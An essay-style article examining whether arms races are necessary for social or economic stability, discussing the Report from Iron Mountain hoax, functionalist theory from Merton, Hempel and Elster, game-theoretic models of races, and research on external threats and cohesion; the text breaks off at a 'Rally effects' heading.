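# Whether arms races are necessary for social or economic stability

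## The claim that societies need arms races

Some writers hold that an arms race benefits the societies that take part in it. They argue that a shared enemy unites people who would otherwise quarrel, weapons orders keep workers employed, military research leads to inventions, and fear of retaliation stops the rivals from attacking each other. Others make the stronger claim that only an arms race can produce these effects, so a society that gave it up would slide into disorder.

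The claim concerns three kinds of stability. A society has social stability when its members accept common institutions and a common government without much unrest, and economic stability when output and employment do not swing sharply. Strategic stability, a term from nuclear policy, means that no rival has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build more arms in peacetime. Rivals in an arms race feel pressure to build, so anyone who says races create strategic stability must mean that they reduce the incentive to strike first. A race can also increase one kind of stability while reducing another, as it might if it kept shipyards busy but made war more likely.

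### What an arms race is

An arms race is a sustained build-up of military power by two or more rivals in response to one another. Britain and Germany had one in the years before 1914, when each considered the other's shipbuilding as it ordered battleships.

Evidence that armies, wars or market competition did some good is not yet evidence in favour of an arms race, because a race differs from all three. War is organised fighting, and it can occur without a race, as a race can without war. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades without fighting each other directly, and Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 without any long build-up against each other. Countries can also hold arms at a steady level without racing. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan still had large battle fleets, but they had agreed to cap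 them. In market competition, Boeing and Airbus answer each other's airliners with new ones to win customers, and neither can use its aircraft to conquer the other.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. A state can sometimes deter with an arsenal of fixed size, so an argument for deterrence is not automatically an argument for racing. An AI race is competition between companies or states to develop more capable AI systems sooner than their rivals. A race between companies is much like market competition, while a race between states is closer to an arms race, at least where the systems have military uses. People already make claims of necessity about AI. For example, David Sacks, the investor whom Donald Trump chose as an AI adviser, has said that stopping AI progress would halt the US economy.

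### The Report from Iron Mountain

The most complete statement of the claim is a hoax, Leonard Lewin's *Report from Iron Mountain*, which the Dial Press in New York published as non-fiction in October 1967. Lewin, a freelance writer, put his name only to the introductory material, in which he said that a Midwestern professor he called "John Doe" had brought him a suppressed government study. In the story, a caller from Washington recruits Doe in August 1963 to a "Special Study Group" of fifteen men, who are to identify the problems the United States would face under permanent peace. The members include an economist, a sociologist, a psychiatrist, an industrialist and a war planner. They meet about once a month for two and a half years. The first and last meetings take place at Iron Mountain, an underground vault near Hudson, New York, where large corporations stored documents and kept emergency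 headquarters for use after a nuclear attack. The group reaches a unanimous conclusion and recommends that the public never see it.

Taken at face value, the argument starts from one value, the survival and stability of society. The group refuses to assume any other, including the importance of human life. It defines peace as total disarmament and uses "war" to mean fighting, preparing to fight, and the "war system" of institutions that surrounds both. It holds that war is itself "the basic social system", rather than an instrument of state policy as most people think, and that governments usually create or inflate foreign threats because the system depends on them. On this view, national defence is the least important thing that armies do, and their non-military functions matter most. These are close to what sociologists call latent functions, effects that help a society persist although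 nobody intends them.

The first function is economic. Military spending lies outside supply and demand, and a government can raise or cut it at will. The group compares it to a flywheel, the heavy wheel that keeps an engine turning evenly, and holds that no other large part of the economy could do the same job. The group considers waste the purpose of this spending and says the United States must destroy at least 10 percent of its gross national product every year. It also remarks that all American depressions came in periods of "grossly inadequate" military spending. This is weak evidence because American peacetime military budgets were small for most of the country's history before the 1940s, so the booms mostly came in periods of low military spending too.

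The group argues that people accept a government's right to rule because an outside enemy might attack. It says regimes that failed to keep the threat credible fell apart in "one instance after another", but gives no examples. It also argues that military spending lets rulers preserve as much poverty as they think society needs as an incentive to work.

The group describes two sociological functions. The army and the draft take in restless young men who might otherwise cause trouble, and an enemy unites everyone else: "Allegiance requires a cause; a cause requires an enemy." For this to work, the enemy must seem more frightening the larger and more complex the society is.

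The group says war has served an ecological function by killing enough people to keep the population in line with the food supply. It objects to war's effect on heredity, because the strong do most of the fighting and dying while the weak survive to have children. It sees some hope in nuclear weapons because they kill the strong and the weak alike.

The last two functions on the list are cultural and scientific. The group claims that all lasting art deals with war and that every important scientific advance began, at least indirectly, with a need for weapons. Its examples include the transistor radio, the assembly line and the lawnmower, which it traces to a revolving scythe that Leonardo da Vinci designed for use against enemy ranks. The claim about art is true only if "war" is stretched to include religious and moral struggle, as the group does. That definition covers Dante, Bach and nearly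 all other art.

The group uses "war" so broadly that only part of its argument applies to arms races. The ecological function depends on people being killed, which doesn't happen in a race that stays peaceful. The economic function requires only spending. The political function, and the part of the sociological function that concerns allegiance, require an enemy that people believe in. These functions seem to call for a large army, but not obviously one that keeps growing. However, the group also says that military spending must rise as the economy advances faster, that the enemy must look more formidable as society grows, and that readiness to fight must keep pace with the enemy. If all that were right, a growing country would need both its own arsenal and its enemy's to keep growing.

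### The search for a substitute

If war serves these functions, a society that wants peace needs something else to serve them. The group requires that any substitute be technically feasible, politically acceptable and credible to the people who live under it. It then sets a test for each function and collects possible substitutes.

| Function | What a substitute must do | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
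| Economic | Consume resources on a military scale, outside supply and demand and under political control | A vast social-welfare programme; endless space research; elaborate disarmament inspections; "Unarmed Forces" that do welfare work around the world |
| Political | Present an outside menace serious enough that people accept government | An all-powerful international police force; a threat from outer space; global pollution; invented enemies |
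| Sociological: control | Contain people who might disrupt society | Service programmes modelled on the Peace Corps; a modern form of slavery |
| Sociological: allegiance | Create a constant fear of personal destruction | Worse pollution; new religions or myths; "blood games"; a scapegoat group inside society |
| Ecological | Keep population in line with supplies | State control of reproduction, with eugenic selection |
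| Cultural | Supply moral conflict as compelling as war | None |
| Scientific | Give research an equal sense of urgency | By-products of the space, welfare or eugenics programmes |

The group rejects welfare spending as a substitute for military spending because it would cost too little. It estimates that providing health care, higher education and good housing for everyone, and ending poverty, could absorb a military-sized budget for less than ten years. By then the hospitals and houses would exist, and their running costs would be an ordinary part of the economy that no government could turn on and off at will. The "Unarmed Forces" would have the same problem. The group thinks space research is a better economic substitute and worth serious study, because the universe is too big for the work ever to run out.

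But a space programme doesn't frighten anyone, and the political and sociological functions depend on fear. Inspectors and international police don't help, because they presuppose that someone might still rearm and so are part of the war system. The group doubts that anyone would believe in invaders from space. Pollution is a more promising enemy, but it would take a generation or more to become threatening enough. The government could deliberately make pollution worse, but the problem has had so much publicity that voters would probably object. That leaves invented enemies, which the group declines to discuss further in case a future government wants to use one.

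*Report from Iron Mountain* does not reject every proposed substitute for war. It says slavery may be "an absolute prerequisite for social control in a world at peace" and that persecution of a minority "warrants careful consideration". According to the report, state control of reproduction would work very well, but it cannot start until peace is complete, because no country will limit its population while it may still need soldiers. The report concedes that a stable society may not need a substitute for war's role in art and science. It expects research to continue at full speed for about two decades after war ends, then slow over at least two more.

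The conclusion is more cautious than the argument before it. The group never shows that a substitute is impossible, and it says that one might be devised for the economic function. It finds only that no programme yet proposed meets all the requirements together. From this it infers that governments must keep the war system until they know exactly what will replace it and are sure the replacement will work. It treats peace as destabilising "until proved otherwise". Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from putting the burden of proof on peace, since no institution could pass such a test before being tried. The group closes by recommending a permanent and secretive War/Peace Research Agency, whose duties would include calculating the best number of people to kill in each outbreak of fighting.

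### The hoax

According to The New Yorker's *A Lefty Reunion* (1996), the idea came in 1966, when the staff of the humour magazine *Monocle* noticed a newspaper report that blamed a dip in the stock market on a "peace scare". Its editor, Victor Navasky, asked Lewin to write a fake suppressed government study on the dangers of peace. The novelist E. L. Doctorow, then editor-in-chief at Dial, agreed to publish it and presented it to his own sales staff as serious non-fiction. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who knew about the deception, vouched for the document in a review under a false name.

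Lewin admitted writing *Report from Iron Mountain* in a 1972 essay in *The New York Times Book Review*. By then the Pentagon Papers and other documents about the Vietnam War had leaked, and he said that some of them "read like parodies of 'Iron Mountain,' rather than the reverse." He had found the usual public discussion of planning for peace stodgy and wanted to widen it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leonard Lewin; Author of Satire on Dangers of Peace* (1999).

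Readers in 1967 had decent reasons to be fooled, because real experts were writing in much the same way. *The war system cannot be allowed to disappear*, an extract from Tinline's history of the affair, describes the influence of Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the military. Kahn had argued in 1960 that the United States could fight a nuclear war and win it. Limond, in *Return to Iron Mountain*, sees the book as the logical conclusion of that cold style of policy analysis. The prose was also convincing, and the footnotes cited real publications. A reviewer in The Spectator (1968) thought Lewin had caught the humourless official manner exactly, and said he hoped it was parody.

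Officials then added to the confusion. When a journalist asked the White House whether the study was real, the staff hedged, and according to The New World, the story reached the front page of *The New York Times*. U.S. News & World Report's *Hoax or Horror?* (1967) described cables telling American embassies to play the book down. It also quoted an unnamed source who "confirmed" that the study group had existed and that President Johnson "hit the roof" on reading its findings. No such group existed, so the source was either mistaken or playing along with the hoax. CJR, a journalism magazine, connects the book's plausibility with growing contempt for government during the Vietnam War.

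Despite Lewin's confession, American militia groups took up the book from the late 1980s as proof of a government conspiracy. Far-right publishers reprinted it without his permission, and he sued. Navasky told The New Yorker that the more Lewin denied the book was real, the more believers took him for part of the cover-up. In 2022, *Is warfare a human destiny?*, a commentary in Responsible Statecraft, called the authorship "still undetermined", fifty years after Lewin had confessed.

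The same commentary concludes that it matters very little whether the book is a satire. This is only partly right. The hoax discredits the claims that rested on the group's authority: the unanimous verdict of fifteen experts, the 604 statistical exhibits they supposedly submitted, and the figure of 10 percent of national product, which a footnote attributes to the group's own computations. But it does not show that the book's arguments are wrong, since a satirist can exaggerate a sound idea as easily as a foolish one.

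Several of these ideas had serious defenders, some of whom Lewin quotes. Frank Pace, a former Secretary of the Army, told American bankers in 1957 that if heavy defence spending speeds up growth, as he suspected, one might accept it on economic grounds alone. In 1962 a panel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that defence spending had built up a large public sector, which gave extra protection against depressions. Louis Halle, who had worked on policy planning at the State Department, wrote in 1963 that the great nuclear arsenals were "essential elements in such stability as exists". The philosopher William James, from whom the group borrows the phrase "moral equivalent of war", believed that military life taught a discipline no society could do without, and proposed to teach it by conscripting young people for hard civilian labour.

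None of these sources quite says that a society needs an arms race. Pace and the panel describe a benefit of military spending, but other spending might bring the same benefit. Halle comes closest, but he is writing about existing arsenals, which two rivals could keep without adding to them. James thinks the discipline is indispensable, but not war itself. Lewin's fictional experts go further than the other four, but even they say only that nobody has yet found a good enough replacement, which is a much weaker claim than that peace would bring disorder. What would have to be true for a society to need an arms race, rather than just benefit from one?

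## Effects, functions and necessity

A society needs an arms race only if it would fall into lasting disorder without one and nothing else could prevent that. Most of the evidence people offer supports weaker claims, such as that a race created jobs, that politicians kept it going for the sake of those jobs, or that its end ruined the towns that built the weapons. All of these can be true of an arms race the society didn't need.

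### Four claims about a race

Suppose a country orders four battleships every year because a rival does the same. Unemployment is low, and someone credits the arms race. This person might mean at least four things.

The weakest claim is that an arms race has a stabilising effect, such as keeping unemployment lower than it would be without the military orders. A stronger claim is that this effect helps to explain why the race persists. Ministers may keep ordering warships partly to win shipyard workers' votes. Another claim is that the country has come to depend on the race. If its welders know no other trade and its port towns have no other large employer, a sudden stop would do real harm, though the country could adjust in time. The strongest claim is that the race is functionally necessary, meaning that the country cannot be stable without it because nothing else can serve the same function.

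Claims about effects, functions and necessity get harder to establish in that order, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A country may depend on an arms race that persists only because both sides are afraid. A country could even need an arms race and not have one, in which case it would be unstable. So showing that an arms race is useful, or even vital, doesn't explain why it exists.

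The claims also lead to different expectations about what happens when a race slows or ends.

| Claim | What should happen when the race slows or ends |
|---|---|
| The race has a stabilising effect | Unemployment ends up higher than it would have been, perhaps only slightly |
| The effect helps explain why the race persists | Governments resist ending the race even after the threat has faded, and resist less when other jobs are plentiful |
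| The country depends on the race | Unemployment jumps after a sudden stop and then recedes as people adjust; a gradual end does much less damage |
| The country needs the race | Unemployment stays high for as long as there is no race, whatever governments try instead; a gradual end only postpones the damage |

Dependence on an arms race is easy to confuse with a need for one because the early effects of ending the race can look the same. Suppose that unemployment is 5 percent during the race and 9 percent a year after it ends. This rise is consistent with either. If the country only depended on the race, unemployment should drift back towards 5 percent as welders find other work and new firms move into the ports. If the country needed the race, unemployment should stay near 9 percent or rise further.

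To be testable, a claim that a society needs an arms race has to say roughly when the trouble would start without one. The right length of time to wait is unclear, since welders can retrain in a year or two but a town that loses its only shipyard may take a generation to recover. A defender of necessity can therefore put off the verdict indefinitely by saying that the disorder is still on its way, much as the experts in *Report from Iron Mountain* did with the decline of science. The social theorist Jon Elster complained about a similar habit among Marxists in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, in a passage Stafforini quotes. In Elster's view, they assumed that every institution under capitalism serves capitalism, and they protected the assumption with a "special gimmick" of changing the time perspective, so that an institution that hurts capitalism today supposedly helps it in the long run.

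### Merton on functions and alternatives

Social scientists had this argument long before anyone applied it to arms races. They noticed that practices often have effects other than those people intend, and the American sociologist Robert Merton introduced terms for describing this in *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957). He defined functions as "observed consequences which make for the adaptation or adjustment of a given system", and dysfunctions as consequences that do the opposite. Manifest functions are those that people intend and recognise, and latent functions are those they neither intend nor recognise.

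Merton's best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest. The ceremony doesn't produce rain, but it gathers the scattered members of the group for a common activity, which may strengthen their sense of belonging. Merton argued that the motive for an action and its function can vary independently. The Hopi hold the ceremony to get rain, whether or not it unites them. Similarly, a government may build battleships only to protect its coast and still unite its citizens or create jobs for welders.

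Merton quotes the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who wrote in 1918 that hostility to criminals has the "unique advantage" of uniting a community, since people with conflicting interests will stand together against a thief or a murderer. This is the common-enemy argument for arms races, with a criminal in place of a foreign power. It also weakens that argument, because if people can unite against criminals, they have at least one common enemy that does not require an arms race.

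Merton did not think that latent effects were always good. He suggested that a propaganda campaign might stir up patriotic feeling, as planned, and also make many people afraid to disagree with official policy. An arms race could easily do both, in which case some of the apparent unity would come from people being afraid to voice their disagreement.

Merton also insisted on specifying whether a function serves a person, a group or a whole society. Deflem (2018) lists three assumptions of earlier functionalists that Merton rejected: that existing institutions are good for society as a whole, that they have only positive functions, and that society could not keep going without them. To be necessary for stability, an arms race would have to be indispensable in this third sense. *The Logic of Explanation in Malinowskian Anthropology* quotes an extreme version of the third assumption from the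 anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, in which every custom and belief is an indispensable "part within a working whole".

Merton replied that a society may well have needs, but it can usually meet them in more than one way. Elwell, in *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, quotes what Merton called a "major theorem": "so may the same function be diversely fulfilled by alternative items". Such items are called functional alternatives. Merton's example was marriage. Americans expect people to marry for love, but people also marry in societies where parents choose the spouse or where marriage is treated as an economic alliance between families.

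The theorem distinguishes a society's needs from the particular means of meeting them, which arguments for arms races tend to confuse. Even if every large society needs some source of loyalty and some way to keep people in work, it doesn't follow that any society needs an arms race. According to *Functionalism in Sociology*, Malinowski's appeal to "vital needs" had the same gap, because he described the needs so generally that he gave no reason why only particular customs could meet them.

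A claim that something is indispensable can also be true merely by definition. If a social system is defined as the sum of all its customs, it cannot survive the loss of any of them, because what remains is a different system. *Report from Iron Mountain* comes close to this when it calls war "the basic social system", since a system defined by war cannot survive without it. To avoid this circularity, one has to measure stability by something that doesn't already include the arms race, such as unemployment, riots or trust in the courts.

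According to Elwell, Merton was still willing to assume, provisionally, that a widespread and lasting practice does more good than harm overall. This seems a reasonable first guess about rain ceremonies but is a much worse one about arms races, for reasons that come from game theory and the politics of weapons buying.

### Hempel's schema

The philosopher Carl Hempel identified the flaw in arguing that something must be present because it is needed. In "The Logic of Functional Analysis" (1959), he asked whether one can explain why something is present by saying what it does. His example was the heart, which circulates blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the circulation is its function, because the animal needs circulation to live. Hempel then tried to turn this into a proof that the heart must be there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out the steps of this argument,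 which is as strong or as weak for an arms race as it is for the heart.

| Step | The heart | An arms race |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system works adequately in a certain setting | This animal is healthy | The United States was a stable society in 1960 |
| (b) It works adequately in that setting only if it meets a certain condition | An animal is healthy only if its blood circulates | A large industrial society is stable only if its people have a reason to stand together |
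| (c) If the item were present, the system would meet the condition | A beating heart would circulate the blood | An arms race with a feared enemy would give people such a reason |
| (d) So the item is present | So this animal has a beating heart | So the United States was in an arms race in 1960 |

Premise (a) is an observation, premise (b) describes a need, and premise (c) describes one thing that would meet it. Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might meet the need. Similarly, rain would make a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed a car.

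In the American case the conclusion happens to be true, which hides the mistake. The mistake is easier to see in the case of Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948 and has been a stable democracy since, so premise (a) holds. If a society's people need a reason to stand together, Costa Ricans need one too, and an arms race with a feared neighbour might well have given them one. It would follow by the same steps that Costa Rica must have been in an arms race, which is absurd for a country without an army.

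Replacing premise (c) with the claim that the system would meet the condition *only* if the item were present makes the argument valid, but Hempel rejected this version because the new premise is usually false. Even the heart isn't strictly necessary for circulation, since surgeons can keep blood moving with an artificial pump. For arms races, the new premise is that people have a reason to stand together only if their country is in a race. This is already the claim that arms races are necessary, so anyone who uses the revised argument to show that societies need them has assumed the conclusion.

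If a society is stable and stability requires a reason to stand together, it follows only that the society has some such reason. That reason could be an arms race, but it could also be a common language, a religion, a memory of past wars, a fair legal system or a pension that people expect the state to pay. Cummins makes the same point about hearts, arguing that one can at best deduce from the fact of circulation that something is circulating the blood.

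The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended the stronger premise, arguing that chlorophyll is, as far as anyone knows, necessary for photosynthesis in green plants. Cummins considers extending this defence by restricting the claim to normal circumstances. Artificial pumps are unusual, and an animal without one needs its heart. An advocate of arms races could similarly argue that Costa Rica is unusual because it is small and has powerful allies, and that a great industrial power may be different.

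Restricting the claim to normal circumstances makes it harder to refute, and it may even be right. But its advocates must then explain which countries count as normal and why the other sources of loyalty fail in them. Cummins also shows that the restriction doesn't always help. The function of the left kidney is to clean the blood, yet a healthy person doesn't need it, because the right kidney can clean the blood alone. Likewise, an arms race and generous unemployment benefits might both steady a country's economy, and the country might be able to lose either one without becoming unstable.

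Even if one could prove that a stable society must have an arms race, this would not explain how the race came about. Cummins compares this to working out the height of a building from the length of its shadow, when the shadow didn't make the building tall. To explain an arms race, one has to say what caused governments to start it and what makes them carry on.

### Elster and Cohen on persistence

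Elster, who is Norwegian, made this demand more precise. He held that a benefit explains a practice only under five conditions:

1. The practice produces the benefit.
2. The benefit goes to some group.
3. The people who carry on the practice do not intend the benefit.
4. The group does not recognise the benefit, or at least does not realise that the practice produces it.
5. The benefit keeps the practice going, through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

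Most arguments of this kind leave out one condition, the feedback loop. In the battleship example, suppose the orders raise wages and well-paid workers vote for the party in power, which is the party that orders battleships. The benefit would then sustain the race, even if nobody intended this or connected the votes with the ships. If well-paid workers were just as likely to vote for an opposition party that wanted to cancel the ships, the orders would still create jobs, but those jobs would not explain the race.

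*Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (Williams, 2004), a set of seminar notes by several students with comments by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, discusses a cereal advertisement that claimed children who eat breakfast do better at school. One student pointed out that social class could explain the pattern. Wright added that even if breakfast did help, the claim would not be a functional explanation, because it concerns only an effect of breakfast. A functional explanation of why children eat breakfast would have to show that doing well at school leads them to keep eating it.

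The conditions about intention and recognition are more controversial. If ministers order ships to create jobs, Elster would call this an intentional explanation, since it rests on what the ministers expected rather than on what the ships did. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, points out the odd result that a benefit everyone openly aims at can't count as a function in this type of explanation. Jackson also describes an intermediate case, in which people don't plan a benefit but notice it later and keep the practice because of it. Arms races probably often work like this. A government starts building ships because it fears an attack, discovers that the shipyards employ many voters, and becomes reluctant to stop. There seems to be little reason to leave such cases out when explaining why races persist.

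Biologists can explain traits by their benefits because natural selection preserves beneficial traits. Elster accepted that market competition can do something similar for firms. A firm with a profitable habit tends to survive even if its managers don't know why the habit is profitable. Could selection also act on countries, so that those with arms races survived and the others collapsed?

Selection among states seems unlikely to explain much. There are only a couple of hundred countries, and they rarely vanish. Jackson notes that a society hardly ever dies as suddenly as an organism does. When states did disappear, a stronger neighbour had often conquered them. Selection of that sort would favour well-armed states because weapons win wars, not because they unite people or give them jobs. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* also argues that, in biology, even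 a history of selection does not explain why one trait is common rather than another that would have served equally well. The same difficulty applies to arms spending, since a government that wanted jobs could have built railways instead.

Elster's main opponent was the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had defended Marx's theory of history as a set of functional explanations. Cohen distinguished between knowing why something happens and knowing how. A person can have good reason to think that giraffes developed long necks because long necks helped them feed, without knowing how this benefit led to longer necks. Darwin later supplied the mechanism for such cases, but it would be strange to deny that people before him could have had evidence for the explanation.

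Cohen proposed getting that evidence by comparing parallel cases. If a benefit explains a practice, the practice should appear where it would bring that benefit and not elsewhere. For arms races, this means checking whether countries enter races, or speed them up, when they have high unemployment or bitter internal divisions that a race would relieve. If united and prosperous countries raced just as often, the hidden benefits would explain little.

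But such a pattern can have other causes. A country with riots in its streets looks weak, which tempts its rival to build more ships, and the country then builds more in return. Its arms race would closely follow its internal troubles only because of the rival, even if the race made those troubles worse. A student in the seminar raised the same doubt about Cohen's method, saying that someone who collects matching cases may mistake a correlation for a cause.

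Elster's demand for a mechanism is the safer one here, since people can invent a benefit for almost any practice and there aren't many arms races to compare. Cohen is still right that evidence can come before a mechanism, but he seems to have moved towards Elster's position. According to *Can Marxism be rescued?* in the London Review of Books, he went on believing that Marx had explained history by functions, but came to agree with Elster that such explanations were indefensible. Their dispute bears on why arms races continue, and neither of them needed to settle whether a race does any good. A race can continue in at least two ways without benefiting society.

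### How a race can continue when both sides lose

Elster thought that social scientists should study how individuals' choices interact, and that game theory was a good tool for doing so. The standard game for an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two countries, A and B, each choose either to race or to show restraint. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each country.

| | B restrains | B races |
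|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B because the game is symmetrical. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. The security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, can produce incentives like these.

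The race lasts because neither side can improve its position by stopping alone, so no hidden benefit is needed to explain it. If A stops while B continues, A falls from 2 to 1. If both stop, each rises from 2 to 3. A minister who warns that stopping would harm the country is therefore correct if he means stopping alone, but that harm is not evidence that the country would suffer if both sides stopped.

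The same game can include the supposed benefits of racing at home. Let *b* be a country's domestic gain from racing, minus the domestic harm and whatever the same money would have achieved if spent on something else. A country that races now gets *b* on top of the number in the table. Mutual racing is worth 2 + *b* to each country and mutual restraint is still worth 3, so the race makes both better off only if *b* is greater than 1.

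Each country does better by racing than by restraint if 4 + *b* is greater than 3, when its rival is restrained, and if 2 + *b* is greater than 1, when its rival races. Both conditions hold whenever *b* is greater than −1. The two countries would therefore race if *b* were 2, which would leave them better off than under mutual restraint, but they would also race if *b* were 0 or −0.5, which would leave them worse off. Since a race could last for decades in either case, its persistence doesn't show whether it benefits them. Merton's provisional assumption that lasting practices do more good than harm is therefore a poor guide to arms races.

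The numbers are only an illustration, and real rivals face each other more than once. Suppose they play the original game every year, and each agrees to hold back until the other races, then to race every year after that. A country that breaks the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 this year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If each year counts for a fraction *d* of the year before, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and breaking it is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so keeping it is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. Governments that care enough about the future, and can see what the other side is building, may therefore be able to hold back even with these payoffs.

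### How a race can continue for the benefit of a few

Building battleships makes some people in a country rich while others pay for it. The prisoner's dilemma leaves this out because it treats each country as a single player with a single interest. In his farewell address in January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, warned Americans about what he called the military-industrial complex, the combination of a large permanent military and a large arms industry, which was new to the United States in peacetime. He accepted that the country needed both, but he feared their "acquisition of unwarranted influence".

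For example, a weapons programme that costs a billion dollars a year in a country with 100 million taxpayers would cost each of them ten dollars on average, which is too little to be worth writing to a legislator about. If the programme ended, the firm that builds the weapon would lose a billion dollars in annual sales, and several thousand of its workers could lose their jobs. The firm and its workers therefore have good reason to lobby, vote on this issue alone, and give money to candidates who support the programme. Officers who run it may also want it to continue, either to help their careers or because they believe in it. The programme can therefore survive even if it is worth less to the country than it costs.

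This is the kind of feedback loop Elster asked for, or nearly so. The orders benefit the industry, which uses its money and votes to get more orders. But the benefit goes to only a part of society, and the loop runs through that part. Jackson makes the general point that an institution's good consequences may go mainly to a few parts of society. The explanation also differs from one based on latent functions, because the people in the loop usually know what they gain.

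In 2012 the US Army wanted to stop upgrading its Abrams tanks for a few years because it had enough modern ones. Congress funded the upgrades anyway. Legislators from Ohio, which had the only factory that did the work, were among those who pressed for the money. They argued that a shutdown would scatter skilled workers whom the Army would need later. This may have been true, and such dependence is a reason to close a factory slowly or keep it running at a low level, but it doesn't show that the United States would become unstable with fewer tanks.

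The tanks were not themselves part of an arms race. But the same pressure can keep one side of a race building weapons after the danger has passed, and the rival may respond to that buildup, so that each country's arms industry helps create demand for the other's.

The military-industrial complex can also be used to explain too much. According to the notes by Williams and the other students, Elster had a similar complaint about Marxist accounts of the state. In those accounts, a policy that makes money for one capitalist serves him, one that costs him money serves his class, and one that annoys the whole class protects the system, so no policy could count against the theory. Someone who blames every weapon on the arms industry makes the same mistake. The explanation is worth something only if spending follows factories and political influence more closely than it follows the threat, and there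 must be cases that could show otherwise. Arms makers do sometimes lose, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 led governments to cancel battleships that their own shipyards were already building.

### Tests for the evidence

To find out whether a society needs an arms race, one can put four questions to each supposed benefit:

- **Does the effect occur?** There should be a measurable change in something like unemployment, trust or the frequency of war, and not just a story about why one would expect it.
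- **Is it due to the race?** A boom during an arms race may come from cheap credit or a good harvest. The comparison that matters is with what would have happened without the race, and one should also separate the race from actual fighting and from a steady level of arms.
- **Is it still there after subtracting the harms?** A race may employ welders and raise everyone else's taxes, or unite most of the population while turning it against a minority. A gain for the arms industry is not yet a gain for the country.
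- **Do societies without a race lack it?** If countries of similar size and wealth do as well without racing, or recover within some years after a race ends, then they have found an alternative, and the race was at most something they had come to depend on.

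## External threats and social cohesion

People often set aside their quarrels when an outsider attacks them. If an arms race has the same effect, it could increase social cohesion, which is the willingness of a group's members to trust one another, cooperate and accept common institutions. Most research on the subject concerns wars and sudden crises, so how well it applies to arms races depends on how much the effect requires actual violence.

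### Simmel and Coser

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Sociology of Conflict*, which appeared in English in 1904, compared a group in a fight to a person who has to pull himself together. In peacetime a man can follow several interests at once, but in a fight he must concentrate all his energy. Similarly, a group at war needs a central command, which is why armies are more centralised than almost any other organisation. As a contrast, Simmel described the Inuit of Greenland, who had no chiefs and, he thought, no warlike instincts. They settled quarrels by singing satirical verses at each other in front of an audience. He used the example to show that war and central power go together, but it also suggests that people can keep order without either.

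Simmel thought that conflict could either unite a group or break it up. In peace, members who dislike each other can keep their distance, but a fight forces them either to put up with each other completely or to part. A danger may unite a quarrelling family for a long time or destroy it forever. Groups at war "are not tolerant", he wrote, because they can't accept members who act independently. He also thought that groups often lose their unity when they lose their enemies, as Protestants did when they split into liberal and orthodox camps. He concluded that it may be wise for a group to "provide for enemies". Lewin's fictional experts had a similar view about inventing enemies.

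In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, Lewis Coser (1956) turned Simmel's remarks into general propositions and added conditions. An outside conflict increases a group's cohesion only if the group is already cohesive enough for its members to think it worth preserving, and if they see the threat as aimed at all of them rather than just some. If either condition fails, the same threat can break the group up. Coser contrasted Britain in 1940, where the German attack drew people together, with France, where it widened existing divisions until the political system collapsed. The comparison is imperfect because the German army occupied France but never reached Britain.

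Coser's conditions weaken the case for an arms race as a cure for disunity, because a threat is least likely to unite the bitterly divided societies that have the most to gain from greater cohesion.

Coser applied his argument to conflicts that a group "prepares for" as well as those it fights, so it should cover arms races. But he thought that groups in a long struggle demand their members' whole loyalty and suppress disagreement, and that when disagreement breaks out anyway, they split or force the dissenters out. He thought open societies instead stay together through many small conflicts that cut across each other. A Catholic worker may oppose a Protestant worker over schools and side with him over wages, so neither can treat the other as an enemy in everything. A long rivalry that suppressed these smaller conflicts could make a society less stable.

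Arthur Stein's *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) reviewed evidence from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science. Stein found that examples of outside conflict increasing cohesion are easy to find, but that the claim is "not uniformly true". The research pointed to conditions much like Coser's: the threat must affect the whole group, and the group must already have some agreement and leaders it will follow. People must also believe that acting together will help. This last condition is hard to meet in a nuclear arms race, because ordinary citizens can do little about enemy missiles beyond paying for defence through their taxes.

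### The Robbers Cave experiment

In the summer of 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about eleven, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys came from similar white, Protestant, middle-class families and did not know each other. Sherif's team divided them into two groups and kept the groups apart for about a week, while the boys swam, hiked and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The team then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with medals and pocketknives for the winners only. Within days the groups were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

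The rivalry seems to have strengthened loyalty within each group. When Sherif's team asked the boys after the tournament to name their friends, only about 7 percent of the choices were boys from the other group. The team then tried bringing the groups together for meals and films, but the boys threw food at each other during the meals.

The team had more success with problems that neither group could solve alone. They interrupted the camp's water supply, and boys from both groups searched the pipeline for the fault. The groups later pooled their money to rent a film and pulled together on a rope to start a truck meant to fetch their food. After several of these tasks, 36 percent of the Rattlers' friendship choices and 23 percent of the Eagles' were boys from the other group. Although rivalry had united the boys within each group, working on shared practical problems brought both groups together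 without an enemy.

This is one experiment with 22 children, in which adults arranged nearly everything. At a similar camp Sherif ran in 1953, the boys refused to turn on each other and blamed the staff for their troubles, and he abandoned the experiment. At another camp, in 1949, he tried to reconcile two hostile groups by giving them a common enemy, a team from outside the camp. This helped for a while, but Sherif objected that uniting some groups against others only makes the eventual conflict larger.

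### Rally effects

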